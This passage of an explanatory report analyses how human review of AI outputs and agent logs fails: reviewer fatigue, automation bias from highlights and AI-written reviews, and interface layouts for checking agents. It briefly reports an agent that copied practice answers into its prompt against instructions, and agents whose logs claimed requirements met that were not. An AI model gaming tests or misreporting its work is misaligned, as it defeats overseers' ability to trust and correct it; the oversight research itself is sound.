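r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

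C is the number of requests a person can handle before their reliability starts to fall. With C = 25, the reviewer is 100% reliable for the first 25 requests, 60% reliable by the 45th, and 20% reliable, the minimum, from the 65th onwards.

| Requests before fatigue (C) | Best share of actions to send to a person | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the person sees everything |
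|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer every request is worse in every row. The extra requests are mostly ones the guard considered low-risk, and they use up the reviewer's good judgement before the dangerous ones arrive. The result therefore depends heavily on where the dangerous requests fall in the queue. With C = 25 and dangerous requests spread evenly, the formula gives about 51% of them let through when the reviewer sees everything. The simulation gives 57%, which suggests that the dangerous requests came somewhat late in the queue.

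Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and that nobody fitted the curve to real people. The assumption that the reviewer starts out perfect looks especially generous, since Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. If real reviewers resemble those testers, keeping them fresh would help, but most of the misses would remain. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break.

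### A simple inverted U

A formula simpler than Turan's shows the same trade-off. Suppose a person gets n requests a day, and the chance of catching an error in any one of them shrinks by the factor exp(−kn) as the daily load grows, where k measures how quickly attention wears thin. If A is the number of errors a completely fresh reviewer would catch per request, then the expected number of catches per day is:

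catches = A · n · exp(−kn)

The slope of this curve is A · exp(−kn) · (1 − kn). It's positive when n is below 1/k and negative when n is above it, so catches peak at n = 1/k. At that point, the reviewer's catch rate has fallen to 1/e, or about 37%, of what it was when they were fresh.

In an example with invented numbers, 2% of requests contain an error, a fresh reviewer would catch 80% of those errors, and k = 0.01, which puts the curve's peak at 100 requests a day.

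| Requests per day | Catch rate | Errors shown in 100 days | Errors caught in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62% | 50 | 31 |
| 50 | 49% | 100 | 49 |
| 100 | 29% | 200 | 59 |
| 200 | 11% | 400 | 43 |
| 400 | 1% | 800 | 12 |

Going from 50 requests to 100 doubles the work but adds only ten catches, and going from 100 to 200 reduces catches by sixteen. A manager who counted only reviews would see steady progress and miss this drop.

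The curve comes from a model, not measured data, and its shape depends on two assumptions. The first is that extra requests are as likely to contain errors as earlier ones. If a guard sends the riskiest actions first, later ones contain fewer errors and the peak comes before 1/k. The second is that the catch rate keeps falling towards zero. If it levelled off at 5%, total catches would eventually start rising again, because reviewers would catch a constant share of a growing number of errors.

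A falling catch rate also isn't enough by itself to make total catches follow an inverted U. If attention fades only with position, the sixtieth request gets less than the tenth, but adding requests at the end of the day doesn't affect the earlier ones and so can't reduce the total. More requests lead to fewer catches only when they reduce the attention other requests get, for example by coming before them or by getting the reviewer into the habit of skimming from the start of the next morning. Anthropic's decline from 17% to 5% is compatible with either case.

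The best number of requests depends entirely on k, and Turan knows of no measured fatigue curve for people reviewing agents' actions. If k were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the peak would be at 50 requests a day, and a team reviewing 100 a day would catch 22 errors in 100 days, compared with 29 at the peak. Measuring the curve would mean randomly assigning reviewers to different daily loads for several weeks, planting the same share of errors in each load, and counting catches and false alarms.

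## How highlights, warnings and AI-written reviews redirect attention

When reviewers have time to check only part of an output or log, a tool can mark passages that may contain errors with a highlight, a warning or a comment from another AI model. These marks usually help reviewers catch the errors they point to. But reviewers who spend longer on marked passages have less time for the rest, and may assume the unmarked passages are correct. Judging whether marks help overall therefore requires knowing whether reviewers also caught the unmarked errors, which many studies don't report.

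### The break-even point

Suppose a tool marks a share m of the errors in an output. Reviewers catch a share h₁ of the marked errors and a share h₂ of the unmarked ones. Their overall catch rate is:

m·h₁ + (1 − m)·h₂

If reviewers without the tool catch a share h₀, marks break even when the two catch rates are equal. Setting the expression above equal to h₀ and solving for m gives:

m = (h₀ − h₂) / (h₁ − h₂)

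Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers catch 50% of errors when none are marked. When some are marked, they catch 80% of the marked errors and 35% of the others. Marking then increases the total caught only if more than one third of all errors are marked (0.15/0.45).

| Share of errors marked | Marked errors caught | Unmarked errors caught | Total caught, of 100 (50 without marks) |
|---|---|---|---|
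| 20% | 16 of 20 | 28 of 80 | 44 |
| 40% | 32 of 40 | 21 of 60 | 53 |
| 60% | 48 of 60 | 14 of 40 | 62 |
| 80% | 64 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 71 |

The tool that marks 20% of errors makes the review worse, although its users catch most of the errors it marks. They might well like it, because they see the errors it helped them find but not the ones they missed.

A low catch rate on unmarked errors doesn't prove that marks did harm, because a tool may mark the easy errors and leave the hard ones. A fair test compares catch rates on the same errors when the tool's marks are shown and when they are hidden. If marks raise the catch rate by G on the errors they point to and lower it by L on the others, they break even when they point to a share L/(G + L) of all errors. In the example, G is 30 points and L is 15, which again gives one third.

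False marks, which point to something correct, raise the break-even share. Suppose the reviewer has ten minutes and spends half a minute dismissing each of six false marks, which leaves 30% less time for everything else. If the catch rate on unmarked errors falls in proportion, from 35% to 24.5%, the break-even share rises to 46%. If the reviewer also learns from the false marks to ignore some real ones, and h₁ falls from 80% to 65%, the break-even share rises to 63%. The reviewer may also believe some false marks and change things that were right, and the catch rate doesn't count these new errors.

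### AI marks on medical images

Radiology has some of the most direct evidence, because researchers know which cancers the software marked and can count the ones that readers missed. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten experienced readers examine 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median catch rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

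The study deliberately included many AI errors, and the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%). If we treat the medians as averages, readers missed about 4.5 more of those 14 cancers with the AI than without it. To make up for this, their catch rate on the 26 marked cancers would have had to rise by about 17 percentage points. If the software had marked 90% of cancers, a rise of less than 4 points would have been enough. The abstract doesn't give the catch rate for marked cancers, so we can't tell from it whether readers found more cancers overall with the AI.

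Surprisingly, in 14 cases without cancer that the AI had wrongly marked, the median false alarm rate fell from 79% to 61% when readers used AI. This is possibly because the software shows a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and marks anything that scores 10 or more, so a mark with a low score may be reassuring. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software marked a normal mammogram in three places, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm on it without AI, but two did with AI.

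Alternatively, readers may have been less willing to report cancer in the second round, which would reduce both the cancers caught and the false alarms. Everyone read the cases without AI first, so the study can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of rereading them.

Readers' eye movements changed much less than their catch rate did. On the cancers that the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers interpret this as reduced search effort. A 6% drop in fixation rate seems too small to explain why the catch rate fell by nearly half, so readers may have looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them because the AI hadn't flagged them. That would be automation bias, though the average fixation rate can't confirm it.

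Marks also took time to examine. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more, although cases with many marks may also have been harder to read. The researchers want software makers to reduce missed cancers without increasing the number of marks, which is difficult because lowering the threshold for a mark would normally reduce missed cancers but add marks.

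*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) found a benefit from AI with a more ordinary set of cases. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They caught 87.2% of cancers with AI and 81.7% without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). A broader measure of how well they distinguished cancers from normal cases improved significantly with AI.

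With AI, the radiologists' fixations also covered less of the breast (9.5%, down from 11.1%), and they spent longer on the area of the cancer (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4). Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is fair if the marks are usually in the right place. The abstract doesn't report results for unmarked cancers separately, so despite the overall gain there could still be a loss on those, like the one Taib and colleagues found. According to the Radiological Society of North America, the team is now testing whether to show the AI's information immediately or only on request.

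### Three radiologists, three responses

In a small pilot study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays twice, first with boxes marking suspected lesions and then, at least two weeks later, without them. The researchers placed the boxes to mark 80% of the 120 lesions. They told the radiologists how accurate the boxes were but falsely said that AI had produced them.

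| X-rays | Readings | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion with a box on it | 288 | 72% caught | 89% caught |
| Lesion without a box on it | 72 | 57% caught | 44% caught |
| No lesion, but a false box | 36 | 14% false alarms | 36% false alarms |
| No lesion and no box | 144 | 15% false alarms | 14% false alarms |

(These figures combine the three radiologists and come from converting the paper's percentages to counts. Half of the lesions without a box had a false box elsewhere on the X-ray. The paper's table doesn't list those cases separately, but its totals imply the results.)

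The boxes raised the catch rate by about 17 percentage points for lesions they marked and lowered it by about 13 points for lesions they didn't mark, so they would need to mark about 42% of lesions to avoid lowering the overall catch rate. They marked 80%, and the overall catch rate rose from 69% to 80%.

But these averages describe none of the three radiologists well. One caught 16 of the 24 unmarked lesions when reading without boxes but only 2 with them. The break-even share for this radiologist was 78%, so boxes that marked 80% of lesions raised the total caught only from 95 to 97. Together, the other two caught 30 of 48 unmarked lesions with boxes and 25 without. They also raised more false alarms when they had boxes, on 19 of the 96 X-rays with neither a lesion nor a box compared with 5, so the boxes may have made them more willing to report a lesion anywhere.

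The eye tracking shows a different pattern from the mammography study. With boxes, the radiologists looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs and spent about five seconds longer on each X-ray, so marks don't always narrow a search. But the researchers analysed gaze only for X-rays with a correctly marked lesion, so the extra coverage doesn't show how the radiologists searched when the boxes missed something. Three people are also far too few to show how common each response is.

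### Highlighting uncertain code

A model writes code one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a tool can show where the model was uncertain by highlighting the tokens that had a low probability. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit.

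These can be very different tokens. When there are many good options for a variable name, each has a low probability even though none is wrong. A model can also assign a high probability to an error, as it might have with "thirty" in the landlord's answer.

The researchers predicted edits by having nine programmers correct the code, six per task, and highlighting the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. Then 30 other programmers each completed three short Python tasks, one with no highlights and one with each of the two kinds. The two methods highlighted almost the same amount of text.

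| Highlights | Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | Tests passed | Highlighted tokens edited | Same tokens edited without highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 min | 38% | | |
| Low probability | 9.6 min | 30% | 26% | 23% |
| Likely edits | 8.6 min | 50% | 65% | 47% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens had no clear benefit. People worked faster when the highlights marked tokens likely to be edited than when they marked low-probability tokens, and they concentrated their changes on tokens that more often needed changing. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. One programmer said of the low-probability highlights that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". False marks can lower h₁ by leading people to ignore the highlights.

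There is no sign that highlighting the tokens likely to be edited reduced editing elsewhere in the code. Programmers edited 13% of the tokens outside these highlights. Without highlights, they edited 21% of all tokens, but that figure includes the tokens that most needed editing. Excluding those tokens, using the paper's other averages, lowers it to about 13% as well. These percentages measure edits rather than errors caught.

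Only one task in the study, which involved converting numbers to base 7, directly tested whether programmers missed an unmarked error. Deleting the single highlighted character made the code pass all the supplied tests but left it wrong in one unusual case. Three of the nine programmers with likely-edit highlights made this mistake, compared with three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of eleven with none. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat the comparison as inconclusive. The likely-edit highlights were also unrealistically good because they came from other people's corrections of the same code, whereas a working tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet.

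### When an AI model reviews the code first

Unlike a highlight, a written review explains what might be wrong. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether starting from one helps. They analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers of small Java and Python programs with planted problems. Developers worked from scratch in a third of the reviews and started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit, in another third. In the rest, they started from a review that identified every planted problem. The researchers had written it but told participants that it was AI-generated.

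| Starting point | Planted problems in the supplied review | Planted problems in the final review (median) | Problems of all kinds in the final review (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 50% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4 review | 42% on average | 50% | 11.8 |
| Complete review | 100% | 100% | 9.6 |

Developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 reported, but their final reviews contained no more of the planted problems than reviews written from scratch. The result is imprecise. If unaided developers catch 50% of the planted problems, developers who start with a GPT-4 review could catch anywhere from about 33% to 66% under the statistical model.

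The study didn't report how often developers caught planted problems that GPT-4 had missed. If they also kept 89% of the planted problems in GPT-4's reviews, they would have found only about 22% of those it missed. This rough estimate mixes an average with a median, and the problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too. Tufano and colleagues still conclude that the supplied reviews biased developers, who added few planted problems to them.

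Developers who reviewed code from scratch commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started with GPT-4's review. Individual reviews covered a similar number of lines in each group, so the difference arose mostly because developers who had the AI review more often commented on the same lines as one another. When a team assigns two people to review a change, the second reviewer adds less if both follow the same AI review.

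The complete reviews suggest that marks don't necessarily stop people from looking elsewhere. Developers who started with a complete review added about 5.6 problems of their own. Those who worked from scratch reported about 5.7 problems besides the planted ones, assuming they found half of the four planted in an average program. GPT-4's review listed nearly nine problems and the complete review only four, so GPT-4's may have had more influence partly because it was longer, but the experiment didn't test length separately.

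Many of the extra problems GPT-4 reported were minor. Two outside developers rated the extra problems 1.6 out of 3 for severity on average, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones. In one program, GPT-4 missed that the code used base 8 instead of base 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal. Even the planted problems were mostly about maintainability, such as duplicated code, rather than silent defects.

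The supplied reviews didn't make developers more confident. They also didn't save time, because developers still had to check each comment against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after people have submitted their own comments. Newer models would probably mark more of the planted problems, but that alone wouldn't make people look harder for the rest.

AI reviews can mark a much smaller share of problems in real projects. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 pull requests with 447 improvements that human reviewers had suggested. ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions that the humans had made. It also raised many other issues, but only about 40% of them were meaningful, so a reviewer would have spent time on the rest for little benefit. The study didn't measure either kind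 of catch rate, because human comments aren't a complete list of what is wrong with a change and nobody reviewed the code with ChatGPT's help.

In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, a 2025 field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, developers generally preferred getting an AI review at the start to asking for help as they went, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This preference doesn't show whether AI reviews affect how well developers catch marked or unmarked errors.

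### Showing novices where experts looked

Marks can also be based on where other people looked. In *GazePrinter*, Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of experienced Java programmers as they read an unfamiliar program, then used data from three of them to guide novices. Their tool ranks the ten files the experts looked at most and puts coloured bars beside the code, with stronger colours where the experts' gaze was more concentrated.

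Forty novices took part, and half of them had the tool for the first of two programs. Those with the tool read the files in an order closer to the experts'. They also seemed to work faster and with less mental effort. However, the group without the tool scored slightly higher on average across the two tasks.

Kuang and colleagues planted no errors, so their experiment didn't measure whether novices caught errors inside or outside the coloured areas. The novices had to understand a program and make small changes, such as changing a button's colour. The experts had also read the program to understand it, and the parts that help a reader do that aren't necessarily the parts that contain faults. In the customer-records example, experts might look mostly at the code that loads the page and barely glance at the permission check. A gaze map made before the AI changed the code also couldn't show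 where experts would look in the new version. For reviewing, it would make more sense to record experts while they search for faults, then test whether novices with the map catch more faults both inside and outside the coloured areas.

### Critics and assistants for human raters

AI companies also use people to rate model outputs, then use those ratings to help train later models. As outputs get harder to judge, a second model can help the rater. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI worked on an early version of this, using critic models that point out faults to human raters. More recent studies have tested other kinds of help and looked more closely at what happens when the assisting model is wrong.

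The form of AI help seems to matter when people check facts in prose. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found that an AI assistant improved people's accuracy overall. But showing the assistant's verdict, explanation and confidence led to overreliance, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. For the landlord, the first kind of help could be a "supported" label beside the thirty-day notice period, and the second an excerpt from the law with the sixty-day requirement. The excerpt still directs attention to one sentence, but the landlord has to compare that sentence with the law. The abstract doesn't give separate catch rates for errors the assistant flagged and errors it missed.

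In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about factual claims, deception by AI systems, unsafe actions by agents and other topics. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

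The researchers tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, in random order and with short reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini broke the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about, leaving the rest to the person.

With Sonnet's help, people's accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With Gemini's, accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions that the AI got right, people became more accurate. The break-even formula works here too, with the AI's own accuracy in place of the share of errors marked:

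| Assistance | Gain where the AI was right | Loss where the AI was wrong | Break-even accuracy for the AI | Actual accuracy of the AI | Change in people's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers (Sonnet) | 7.3 points | 16.1 points | 69% | 65% | −0.8 points |
| Question in parts (Gemini) | 11.5 points | 14.4 points | 56% | 63% | +2.0 points |

(The break-even figures are calculated from the paper's results, as is Gemini's accuracy.)

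Sonnet was slightly below its break-even point and Gemini slightly above, so the overall changes were small even though people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. These losses may be larger than those from highlights that miss an error, because a wrong answer from an assistant is more misleading than a missing highlight. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparisons are observational and don't establish that the assistance caused the changes. They judged whether the AI was right by its standalone answers, which sometimes differed from what it showed people.

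Giving people alternative answers did little to stop them deferring to Sonnet. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception by AI and 16% on questions about values. They didn't know which answer was Sonnet's top one, so they may have found its reasons for the wrong answer more convincing.

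Judging agents' plans was the task most similar to reviewing action logs. Without help, people identified 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans. This fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's, while accuracy on safe plans rose. The suggestions may have made people more inclined to call a plan safe, without making them better at telling safe plans from unsafe ones.

One way to avoid this influence is to have people and AI judge separately and combine their answers afterwards. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

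It is difficult to find a rule for when to trust the AI and when to trust the person. Jain and colleagues got better results by combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence than by using either alone, but they studied only fact-checking. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and answer sources. They chose the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, and accuracy still averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. The AI's confidence was often a poor guide to which of its answers were wrong, so rules based on it couldn't reliably identify when to trust the person instead.

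## How the layout of a review interface changes what is caught

Besides marking particular passages, a tool can replace the action log with a summary, link each claim to its evidence, or reorder the items. Designers have proposed many such layouts, but researchers have rarely measured whether they help people catch more errors. The most direct evidence comes from two small follow-ups to the Magentic-UI study in which people mostly opened the log only when the answer looked odd.

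### Three ways to summarise a log

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 employees of a large technology firm the results of finished tasks and asked whether each answer was correct. Eight of them had taken part in the first study. Beside each answer was a summary of the agent's work in one of three designs:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
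- The cited summary explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- The specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made.

The full log was always available in another panel. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and based them on the agent's own account, so the specification showed a tick for any requirement that the agent wrongly logged as met.

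Each participant judged three answers per design, two of them wrong.

| Design | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers | Average time on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 427 s | 320 s |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 294 s | 574 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 542 s | 492 s |

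(The counts come from converting the paper's percentages. Times include thinking aloud and typing.)

The specification did best, but each design had its own tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to spot. In one of them, the agent listed five gyms near a museum when only two were close enough. In one flowchart task, it linked to the wrong database for the dog genome, an error most people would find much harder to recognise. The times also suggest that the tasks mattered, because the cited summary was the fastest design for wrong answers and the slowest for right ones, and it's hard to see why the design alone would cause that.

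The scoring also differed between designs. Participants could answer "insufficient information", and the researchers decided for each task whether to count this as correct. They accepted it for both of the wrong answers shown with the cited summary, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other designs. The flowchart and the specification differed by six judgements, which could be chance even if the tasks were equally hard.

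If the specification did help, it may have been because it was awkward to use, which made participants do more of the checking a reviewer is supposed to do. They went back to the original log eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary. Some complained that the specification was cut off from the agent's process, and one said they had to check most of the agent's path themselves.

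None of the designs made checking quick. Before each task, participants estimated how long it would take by hand, and the average estimates were between 7.1 and 7.7 minutes. Reviewing took an average of 6.5 minutes with the flowchart or the cited summary and 8.7 with the specification. The highest estimate participants could choose was "10+", so the true average estimates may be higher, and thinking aloud slowed participants down. Even so, the agent saved them little time if they intended to check its answer.

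### Why a sensible process is convincing

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. Six of the 12 said something like this. One believed the answer because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

A sensible plan is weaker evidence of a right answer when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person. A colleague who describes a sensible method has usually thought about the problem and will often carry out the method properly, so it is natural to infer that their answer is right. Language models can produce a sensible plan much more reliably than they can carry it out. Suppose, with invented figures, that the process looks sensible in 95% of runs that end in a right answer and 85% of runs that end in a wrong one. If half of all answers are wrong, seeing a sensible process raises the chance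 that an answer is right from 50% to 53%.

A flowchart makes this worse because it shows which steps the agent took but not how well it carried them out. For the agent that was supposed to clean up the mailing list, the boxes might read "find duplicates", "delete duplicates" and "report result". A successful run would produce the same flowchart, and the "0 rows affected" would be inside the second box.

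The process can still reveal a missing step. Six participants used it to find errors or gaps, and one noticed that the agent had never checked whether people who recommended a hike had children, which the task required. A flowchart may therefore be reasonable for checking whether the agent left something out, but poor for checking the steps it did take.

Displayed evidence could be just as reassuring. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the summary seemed to show support for every criterion they could think of. Five skipped some of the screenshots when several supported the same point. Participants disagreed about which design was best. On average they liked the specification most and the original log least, but the eight who ranked the designs for checking put the original log first because of its detail.

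### Joining the requirements to the log

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled the log to the relevant text and screenshot, and highlighted the evidence. The original layout had the same text and screenshots without these additions.

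Twelve new participants from a large technology firm each judged two right and two wrong answers with each layout. The answers came from GPT-5 runs. Unlike in the second study, the researchers balanced the tasks across the layouts, so the comparison is fairer. Participants could use a web browser and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

The effect size in the table, Hedges' g, is the difference between the layouts in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. The researchers treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

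| Measure | Original layout | New layout | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when they caught a wrong answer | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
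| Confidence when they missed a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new layout and 35 with the original. The paper doesn't give separate catch rates, but its averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each layout. The new layout scored higher only because participants rejected none of the right answers, compared with two under the original. So the new layout didn't raise the catch rate in this sample, which is far too small to rule out a real improvement or decline.

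Participants who caught a wrong answer did so about 41 seconds sooner with the new layout, but the interval for this difference includes zero, so the layout may not have sped them up.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original layout, participants were much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer (3.6) than when they accepted a right one (5.0), so a manager could have sent hesitant approvals to a second reviewer. With the new layout, they were about equally sure in both cases (4.8 and 4.7), so hesitation would no longer have been a warning sign. This finding needs replication because it rests on only 11 missed errors per layout, the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero, and it is one of several comparisons.

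### The possible effect of wrong ticks

As in the second study, the green ticks were based on the agent's account, so some could be wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these wrong ticks may explain some of the extra confidence, because they were so easy to see. One participant complained that a tick made the system seem "100% confident".

Highlighting a possible error draws the reviewer's attention to it, but a tick can make checking seem unnecessary. A reviewer who has five minutes and sees all eight requirements ticked has reason to stop early. However, the study didn't compare versions with and without ticks or report how many of the missed errors had a wrong tick beside them. The highlighted evidence could by itself have made people more confident, as it did for some participants in the second study.

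Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest to confirm. Nine of the 12 checked details such as arithmetic, and four checked whether screenshots matched the text. An output can pass these checks and still contain an error, as when an agent correctly adds up ticket prices after guessing one of them.

Having a browser may have made the differences between layouts smaller than they would be in practice, because many participants used it to do the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake, so people might depend more on the ticks in ordinary use.

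### Looking up facts in a log

Other designs keep the whole log and make it easier to navigate. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, describe a program for supervising several agents at once. It shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Opening a desk gives several views of the same log:

- An activity feed separates the agent's reasoning from its tool calls and their results.
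- A timeline shows how long the agent spent on each part of the task.
- A console shows the commands it ran and their output.
- A files tab previews what it produced.

Eight people each answered questions about two logs, using AgentGUI for one and an existing program, the Hermes Dashboard, for the other. The logs came from runs of 19 to 40 minutes in which an agent either trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for answering medical questions. Each log had 14 or 15 questions, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had written.

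Participants answered questions faster with AgentGUI than with the dashboard (90 versus 145 seconds per question, p = 0.023) and more accurately (93% versus 80% correct, p = 0.031). A score of 50% lowered the dashboard's average; if that was one person's score, the other seven averaged about 84%. Participants also found AgentGUI less demanding and less frustrating.

This is decent evidence that AgentGUI helps people find information in a log when they know what they want. The quiz included guidance on where to look, so that unfamiliarity with the programs wouldn't distort the results. But a reviewer who is looking for unknown errors gets neither the question nor the guidance. Almost anyone asked how many rows the deletion command affected could search for the command and answer "none", but it is harder to think of asking. A reviewer who has found nothing also can't tell whether the log is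 sound or whether they need to keep reading, whereas someone looking up a fact can stop once they find it.

In one of the logs, the agent copied answers to the practice questions into its final prompt, even though its instructions prohibited this. The prompt scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. Zhao and colleagues could have made a good test by giving people this log and asking only whether they would use the result, but their study measured something else.

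AgentGUI also includes an automated manager that turns a task into a list of criteria and checks each one against the log and the files. The researchers wrote the Magentic-UI specification by hand, so a working version would need something similar. In a separate experiment, one audit by the manager raised the share of tasks a small model completed from 44% to 78%. The scoring checked only whether the required files existed, so the result is weak evidence of how often the manager would approve a file with the wrong contents.

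### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach has reviewers form their own view before the AI can influence it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which it credits to Buçinca and colleagues. The person sees the same information as the AI, makes a prediction, and only then sees the AI's prediction. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function because it forces people to think when they might otherwise just agree. If the two predictions differ, the person has a specific disagreement to investigate.

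According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), for single decisions, making people commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's, or temporarily withholding information, has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But in a study with 373 participants, three such interventions failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. They worked particularly badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

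The same paper cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. This could help explain the Magentic-UI results. If reviewing takes about as long as doing the task by hand, people have little reason to study the evidence, however well the interface presents it.

Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer works best when the answer is short. A doctor can write "high risk" before seeing the AI's rating, but nobody will write a 3,000-word memo or a 400-line diff just to check one. Reviewers of longer work could instead decide on a few results they expect before reading it. A person checking the billing function from the coding-agent study could work out the correct total for a charge and a refund by hand, then run the agent's code. But they would have to think of testing refunds,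 and most of the misses in that study happened because reviewers didn't choose a relevant check.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses a procedure that fits long outputs better. People read an AI's plan and draft, then answer questions about its assumptions or about what would happen if something changed, and only then submit their evaluation. Because they have already seen the AI's work, the questions don't protect them from its influence as making an independent judgement first would. But the questions may lead them to doubt an assumption they would otherwise accept, such as that the aquarium family lives outside Washington State.

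### Showing what nobody checked

Most interfaces show what the agent did, but reviewers have to work out what it left undone. In the second Magentic-UI study, one participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. The participant thought the other designs suggested confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any". The researchers added the yellow question mark in the third study in response to comments like this. They tested it only together with the rest of the new layout, so its separate effect is unknown.

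An interface can also show what the reviewer hasn't checked. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, propose that code review tools show which files the reviewer has opened, commented on or left untouched, and warn when the comments are all on a few files. In their analysis of 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects, each additional file in a pull request reduced any given file's odds of getting a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would reduce the odds by about 60%. A file with a 30% chance of a comment in a small change would have about a 15% chance in one with ten more files. A reviewer could easily fail to notice in a long list that a smaller share of the files has comments, and a display of untouched files would make this obvious.

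The researchers didn't test such a coverage display, and the file-order experiment described earlier suggests that it might show too little. In that experiment, Fregnan and colleagues recorded which files were on the screen. The last of the five files was visible for 6.1 minutes on average, a long time for about 45 lines. When that file contained the defect whose detection depended on position, 32 of 50 reviewers still missed it. A coverage display would have marked the file as viewed for most of them, and might have made them more confident that they had finished.

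Such a display is more reliable when it marks something as unopened than when it marks it as opened. If nobody opened step 112, the reviewers can't have read its output, "0 rows affected". But reviewers may start opening files just to clear the warnings, which would make the record look better without improving the review.

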